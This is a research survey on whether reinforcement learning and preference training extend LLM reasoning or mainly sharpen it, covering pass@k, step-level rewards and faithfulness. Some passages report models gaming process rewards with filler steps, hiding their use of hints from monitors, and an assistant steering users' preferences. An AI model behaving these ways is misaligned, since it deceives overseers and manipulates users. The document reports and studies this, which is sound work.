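Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checked answers. In mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B on problems ranging from school level to AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and questions about images.

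The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run on 2,000 competition problems, the single-attempt success rate on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

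Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the original models. An original model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, to make its solutions as varied as the original's, did not close the gap between the two models.

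Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. It had learned from a stronger model's solutions rather than its own.

Reinforcement learning also taught the model to solve in one attempt only some of the problems that the original model could solve in many. Across six algorithms, the trained model's score with one attempt (pass@1) was 43 to 44 points below the original's score with 256 attempts (pass@256). This comparison is harsh on the trained model, because pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes that someone can use the answer key to pick out the correct one.

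Later work with newer models found a similar pattern. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but pass@256 barely changed, going from 61.6% to 61.4%. The set of problems a model can solve can change even when the total stays about the same. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't.

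### Could lucky guesses explain it?

One objection is that a large k rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024 attempts. A model that writes more varied answers is more likely to get one right by luck.

Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the original model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The trained model also had 25, of which 23 had one. On AIME, the figures were five of six for the original model, excluding one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. These samples are small, but guessing doesn't seem to give the original model much of an advantage.

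Formal proofs give better evidence because a proof checker accepts only complete and valid ones, so a model can't get credit for a lucky answer. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO and tested it on 200 theorems in the proof language Lean. The trained model did much better than the original when given 1 to 16 attempts, but worse when both were given hundreds of attempts.

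### Why rare solutions disappear

The cause is partly that GRPO reinforces only the correct solutions it happens to sample. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often it updates the policy on a problem without seeing a particular rare kind of correct solution. If μ is the chance of any correct solution, τ is the chance of the rare kind, and N is the group size, the probability is

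(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance that the rare solution is missing from the group. The other two remove the groups that are all right or all wrong, which cause no update. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the probability that a group causes an update but lacks the rare solution is 48% for groups of 2, 84% for groups of 8, 52% for groups of 32 and under 1% for groups of 256. The probability is near its highest at the common group size of eight, because small groups often cause no update and large ones usually include the rare solution.

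Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B. Their method, F-GRPO, multiplies the advantages in each group by (1 − the group's success rate)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5, so problems the model already solves have less influence. CISPO is another method related to GRPO. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
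| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |
| CISPO, groups of 8 | 39.5% | 73.2% |
| CISPO with the F-GRPO weighting, groups of 8 | 39.5% | 76.8% |

Reinforcement learning can therefore improve both measures without the fall that Yue and colleagues saw. But on three tests outside mathematics, the original Qwen2.5-7B had an average pass@256 of 70.7%, higher than every trained version. Training that widens the range of solutions in one subject may still narrow it in others.

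GRPO can miss rare correct solutions when sampling, and it can also fail to reinforce the ones it does sample. He et al. found that training usually raised the probability of the correct proofs that were already most likely, but almost never raised that of the rarest. Raising pass@N requires raising the probability of solutions that appear about once in N attempts, so this bias matters most when N is large.

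Their remedy gives correct proofs a higher reward when they are less probable. In a group of 32, a correct proof receives 0.75 if it is the most probable and nearly 1 if it is the least probable. They combined this with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model and two passes over each batch. During one pass through 9,600 training theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the original model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860 and the revised version 8,065. The revised method also did better with many attempts on the held-out theorems, though its pass@1 was slightly lower.

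In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead cut the weight of all correct solutions to a tenth, so that training mostly made wrong ones less likely. Given 256 attempts, the trained model matched the original model, whereas ordinary GRPO had fallen behind it on two of three tests. However, reducing the weight could make training unstable.

### Getting the accuracy without training

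If reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability, better sampling from the original model should give similar accuracy. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by drawing whole solutions from a sharpened distribution:

p_α(τ | x) ∝ p(τ | x)^α

With α = 4, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model has four possible solutions to the pens problem. One opens with "12" and has probability 0.4, and the other three open with "Each" and have probability 0.2 apiece. At the equivalent low temperature, the model opens with "Each" 84% of the time, because that opening has more total probability. Sharpening whole solutions makes it open with "12" 84% of the time, because the most likely single solution starts that way.

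Nobody can compute the sharpened distribution exactly, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. Their algorithm then picks a random earlier point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions. It repeats this step ten times before moving to the next block. The procedure uses no answer key or reward model.

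| Method, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, 500 problems | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched GRPO on mathematics, the subject of the training, and beat it on programming. Over many attempts at each problem, power sampling also kept the original model's range of solutions, which GRPO did not. But lowering the temperature alone accounted for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH, so much of the apparent benefit of training came from comparing the trained model with an original sampled at a poorly chosen temperature.

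In this case, it is fair to describe training as storing the results of a search. Power sampling generates about nine times as many tokens per question as ordinary sampling, and GRPO gets similar accuracy without the extra tokens. More efficient sampling methods reduce this saving, so a trained model must answer more questions before it has saved as much compute as its training used. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy to Karan and Du's procedure at 7 to 40 times the speed.

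The method works less well on harder problems. When Zhang and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling, 16.7% for always choosing the most likely token and 23.1% for the GRPO-trained model. On MATH, it recovered only 18% of the gain from training. Their limit of 8,192 tokens may have lowered its AIME score, since more of its solutions ended without an answer.

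They then combined the two models. The original model wrote the text, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the trained model's choice was used. The trained model supplied only 4% of the tokens, but the combination recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Making the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%.

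The original model could therefore write almost all of a successful solution, but it often chose the wrong token at a few important points. Using its own preferred token at those points recovered only about half of the gain, so training had changed which token the model preferred there, not just strengthened its existing preferences. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so the better choices evidently did not require the trained model's narrower range of solutions.

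### Problems that repeated sampling did not solve

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning has to run for longer before it adds ability. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* found that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the original model failed even when sampled many times.

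Longer training doesn't always keep adding ability. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked pass@1024 while training a model with about a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. In that run, training first extended the range of problems the model could solve and later made the model more reliable.

Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the clearest case of training going beyond repeated sampling. They built an artificial task so that they would know everything in the model's original training. The model learned rules for replacing short strings of letters with a single letter. Each problem gave it a long string to reduce to one letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could replace "bae" with "a"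 in one step. Its original training contained no such shortcuts.

On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the original model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model reliably solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had trained only on the three easier levels, where the original model sometimes succeeded. The shortcuts it learned there also worked on the harder problems, which explains how it improved on problems that would have given it no reward at first.

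Fine-tuning on the model's own successful solutions improved results faster at first but then stalled. It trained the model to repeat both the valid and invalid steps in those solutions, whereas GRPO compared successful attempts with failed ones, which discouraged many of the invalid steps.

A repeat of the experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. After first learning to remove one logic gate at a time, the model rarely solved the harder problems, even in 1,024 attempts. Each of the four harder levels had 40 problems, and after GRPO the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required.

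The token limit made these problems hard, and the original model could already apply every elementary rule. Training taught it to combine the rules into shorter procedures. A language model also gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is impossible for it. A "new" solution can only be one that was too rare to find in any realistic number of attempts, and these solutions seem to have been that rare.

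With outside help, a model can also make progress on problems it always fails. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used a teacher-guided curriculum to train models on 128 such problems. On average, this worked at least as well as ordinary GRPO on 2,000 problems, and it raised pass@k on AIME at every k up to 256. Because the models relied on a teacher, this is closer to distillation than to a model improving by itself.

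Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is "unsolvable" for a model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a model with a 5% success rate on a problem is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Yet eight attempts at the same problem will all fail 66% of the time.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It finds that reinforcement learning mostly reuses the original model's internal features and improves performance on easy problems far more than on hard ones. Training on hard problems can extend what the model solves, but it also makes the model forget some easier problems, and this loss can hide the gain in pass@k. The paper predicts less forgetting on subjects outside the training data. Plyusov and colleagues' results don't fit that prediction well, since ordinary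 GRPO with groups of eight lowered pass@256 by 15 points outside mathematics and by 6 points within it.

When training does go beyond the original model, the model learns solutions that a single search could not have found. Each round starts from a policy that earlier rounds have improved, as in expert iteration, so later rounds can find solutions that were too rare at the start.

### What preference training added in Sequent-Prover

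Most of this debate concerns reinforcement learning, but *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on DPO. Its models translate a problem into a formal program, run the program through the logic solver Z3, correct any errors and answer. DeepSeek-V4 Flash generated the training trajectories. The student models first learned to imitate trajectories that had a right answer and a meaningful solver check, then trained with DPO to prefer those to failed or poorly supported ones.

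They tested each model four times on 7,254 problems. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average accuracy | Right at least once in four | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

With four attempts at each problem, the SFT and DPO versions both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version solved 25 others and the SFT version solved 8 others, so DPO added a net 17 problems. The number solved on all four attempts rose by more, about 180. Even the gain of 17 may reflect greater reliability. If the success rate on a problem rises from 20% to 40%, the chance of solving it at least once in four attempts rises from 59% to 87%, even though the model could already solve it.

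Four attempts are too few to find the limits of either model, and many of the questions were multiple choice. The results show that DPO mainly improved consistency here, but they don't rule out some new ability.

Ganguly and colleagues also compared training with extra sampling, on 180 held-out problems. The trained model was right 86.9% of the time on a single attempt, using about 17,000 tokens. The original model solved 84.8% of the problems at least once in four attempts, using 111,000 tokens, and 91.1% at least once in sixteen attempts, using 444,000. One attempt by the trained model was therefore about as good as four by the original, even if someone could always pick out the right answer from the four. Some of that advantage came from the teacher's trajectories rather than from any search by the student.

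*Learning to reason* compared DPO with additional SFT that used the same amount of training computation. On 1,000 problems from five harder tests, the additional SFT gave nearly the same consistency as DPO.

| Training | Average accuracy | Right at least once in four | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |

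DPO was slightly ahead of extra SFT on average accuracy and on problems solved at least once, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the gain in consistency may therefore have come from more training on good trajectories rather than from comparing them with bad ones.

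## Is a preferred trajectory sound reasoning?

Accuracy, pass@k and the outcome check used in training all count the lucky solution to the pens problem (12 − 3 = 9, 9 − 1 = 8) as correct. How much this matters depends on how often correct answers come from flawed reasoning like this.

### How often right answers come with wrong steps

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics look for the first wrong step in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, which would pass an outcome check, they found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The share was higher on harder problems for every model.

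Their standard was strict, since a missing justification could count as an error. It was also hard to apply. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of up to five experts agreed on them.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested much stronger models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false statement. Eight of those errors were in a line of thought that the model later abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions, about 1%, had no valid argument for their answer. In one, the question was whether the resonance frequency rises or falls when a player puts a mute on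 a violin's bridge. The model correctly answered that it falls, but its explanation was about the amplitude.

The drop from 52% to 16% is an imperfect measure of progress, because the subjects differ and Yeadon and colleagues did not count missing justifications as errors. Still, their breakdown suggests that when a current model answers a hard question correctly, its main argument usually holds.

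*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model found a right answer with valid reasoning for 26.7% of the problems. Counting right answers regardless of reasoning would add 31.2 percentage points. High pass@k scores can therefore overstate what a model can do, although Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning behind most of the rare right answers they checked by hand.

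Some of the faulty solutions worked by numerical coincidence, like the lucky pens solution. Mang and colleagues' example is reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Others contained what they call miracle steps, where the right answer appears without following from the working. To see whether the model already had the answer, they made it answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely responses. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of faulty solution. They think the model had memorised some of these answers, which an outcome check rewards as much as answers the model works out.

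Larger models also reached right answers through faulty reasoning on problems chosen to provoke it. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions for which their small model's right answers had all come from faulty reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was faulty in 4 of its 29 right answers to these questions, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25.

### Training on answers compared with training on steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of label. DeepMind's researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways and had people check the steps in 200 correctly answered solutions from each version. One version learned from human-written solutions, which supervise every step. Another trained repeatedly on its own solutions that reached the right answer, as in STaR. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per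 problem, and either a vote or a reward model picked one.

| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training on right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Self-training on right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
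| SFT on human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Self-training on solutions an outcome reward model rated highest | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar final-answer errors, but self-training on right answers left far more faulty reasoning (19.8% against 11.4%). In one solution, the self-trained model calculated that a man uses 6 face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied to get the correct 12. The human raters often disagreed, but self-training did worse whether the count included only errors that both raters marked (7.9% against 4.8%) or all errors that either marked (31.7% against 18.0%).

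The last row is surprising because that version also learned only from final answers, through the outcome reward model. That reward model's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. The researchers suggest that recognising a good step is easier for the model than computing the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

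The absolute figures are out of date, but newer work still finds a difference between the two kinds of training. In *FaithRL* (2026), GRPO did not meaningfully improve the share of steps that matched a reference solution. Rewarding individual steps raised that share from 52.3% to 68.3% among correct GSM8K answers.

### Why the answer key doesn't help a judge find bad steps

A developer who wants labels for each reasoning step could give a model judge the known answer, expecting it to judge better. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with eight models as judges. Among solutions with a wrong final answer, the share that the judges caught rose by 30 percentage points when they knew the correct answer. Among solutions with a right final answer but a wrong step, the share fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance.

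They then told seven of the judges that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The share of these solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate judge without an answer key, flagged 83% of these solutions with no key and 19% with the false one. In 98 of 177 cases where a judge had located the first error exactly without a key, it accepted the solution when given the false key.

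A judge with an answer key therefore mostly checks the outcome a second time. It would probably still accept the lucky pens solution, the case where a step label is most useful. Answer keys can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed were wrong or physically meaningless. In training, a judge using a wrong key would reject sound trajectories and reward whatever reasoning reached the key's answer.

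### How a policy exploits step scores

DeepSeek's researchers expected a policy to exploit any learned PRM. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. A right answer earned 5 points, and each step earned up to 1 more from a PRM trained on rollout labels. The policy learned to pad its solutions. In one, the first steps included "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps were single words or an emoji, but each scored above zero, and the total came to 146.

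When step scores are added up, every extra step raises the total, so six filler steps scored 0.9 each add more than a right answer does. Jiao and colleagues multiply the step scores, which favours fewer steps.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

min(r − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.97 earns nothing and a step that scores 0.4 loses 0.5, so padding can't raise the total. The other remedy uses relative scores. Each step earns its own score minus the next step's, and the final step earns nothing from the PRM because the outcome check covers it. For a solution of K steps, the sum is

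(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_{K−2} − r_{K−1}) + r_{K−1} = r₁

The total reward depends only on the first step's score, however many steps the policy adds. Likewise, the rewards from any later step k onwards add up to that step's score, r_k, so training still credits each step with its own score.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Outcome check only | 30.6% |
| With unmodified PRM scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
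| With clipped scores | 30.3% |
| With relative scores | 30.7% |
| With both remedies | 31.4% |

The remedies prevented the collapse, but adding the PRM then improved on the outcome check alone by less than a point. A gain that small could be chance for one model, though Gao and colleagues saw gains on nearly every model they tried. They measured only final answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the steps became sounder.

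Training with DPO on stored pairs gives the policy less opportunity for this, because the PRM scores the solutions before training starts. Repeated rounds would bring the risk back, because the PRM would then score solutions from a policy that had already learned which solutions it scores highly.

### Soundness and faithfulness

A trajectory is sound if its steps support its answer. It is faithful if those steps are what led the model to the answer. If a model reached 8 pounds by subtracting 3 and then 1, the lucky solution is a faithful record of unsound reasoning. If the model remembered the answer and then wrote 12 ÷ 3 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8 to fit, the solution is sound but unfaithful. Step labels can detect the unsound reasoning in the first case but not the unfaithfulness in the second, because the written steps there are correct.

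Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether a model uses its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, made the model answer, and recorded the probability p_k of the answer it had originally given. They compared this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

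JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning. Another measure, sufficiency, is closer to soundness. A second model reads the reasoning with the answer deleted, and the reasoning passes if that model reaches the same answer with and without seeing the question.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. The model's use of its reasoning fell on 19 of them, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On puzzles where both ended very low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better, so the reasoning had not been necessary. Labelling steps on such puzzles would mean grading text that had little effect on the answer. A little supervised fine-tuning on good solutions before RLVR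 raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy.

### What reinforcement learning does to faithfulness

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Outcome-based reinforcement learning improved faithfulness modestly, then the gains levelled off. When the training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

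An experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows how an outcome reward can have this effect. A model learned arithmetic from problems with hints. 75% of the hints were right, so the model could get about that share of the answers right by copying them. As training went on, it followed wrong hints more often but rarely mentioned them. The outcome check covered only the final answer, so it didn't penalise the omission.

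Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models and found much higher rates of acknowledgement, from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 74.8% of the time, almost twice the original rate. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The rate also depends heavily on the judging method, as a second method gave DeepSeek-R1 94.8%. It varied with the type of hint too. Models acknowledged using a leaked answer key 79% of the time, but acknowledged following a supposed earlier answer of their own only 36% of the time.

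Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue against using the hint test to judge faithfulness, because an explanation that leaves out one influence can still describe the rest of the reasoning accurately. They call such an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. In some of their models, more than half of the solutions that failed the hint test passed another test of whether the reasoning affected the answer. Sampling more solutions also raised the chance that at least one would mention the hint, up to 90% in some settings. But this worked for hints attributed to a professor and hardly at all for hints in hidden-looking data tags, and it doesn't help someone who reads only one solution. Their objection is a good reason not to read 25% as the share of honest reasoning, but an overseer looking for a particular influence still needs the model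 to mention it.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small reasoning models through 800 steps of GRPO. Their monitorability score multiplies the share of influenced solutions a monitoring model catches by the share of uninfluenced ones it correctly clears. Training on mathematics raised the score by as much as 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but it then fell by 0.04 from that peak. Training on a mixture of subjects and precise instructions raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. The early improvement Chen and colleagues saw therefore seems real, but how long it lasts depends on the training data. Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depend more on the reasoning.

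Full-scale training does not necessarily make explanations worse. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour, and finds that Olmo 3's explanations became more helpful over the course of post-training. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored highest after the final extended run of RLVR.

Rewarding the content of written reasoning can, however, make it less informative to people who read it for oversight.

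### When to label steps

The first argument for labelling only outcomes is that the answer to a GSM8K problem takes one to four tokens, while a worked solution takes hundreds. An outcome check is also more consistent than the people or models who mark steps. In a study by Yeadon and colleagues, when physicists and model annotators both found an error in a solution, they named the same step only 51% of the time. A policy can't pass an outcome check by padding its solution, and it can still use methods that no labeller would have thought of. If nearly all of a strong model's right answers already rest on a valid argument, there is little for step labels to correct.

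Step labels are more useful when someone will rely on the working, such as a student who needs a correct explanation. Wrong explanations that reach the right answer are hard to filter out automatically. Step labels can also improve results on hard problems. Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a model that graded each whole solution against a marking scheme for that problem. The share of AIME problems that their small model solved with valid reasoning within 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell by 71%.

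Outside mathematics, bad steps can be an effective way to get a good result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* gives the example of an assistant that is trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction and might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rated each action separately, the assistant would get no reward for changing what a user wants later.
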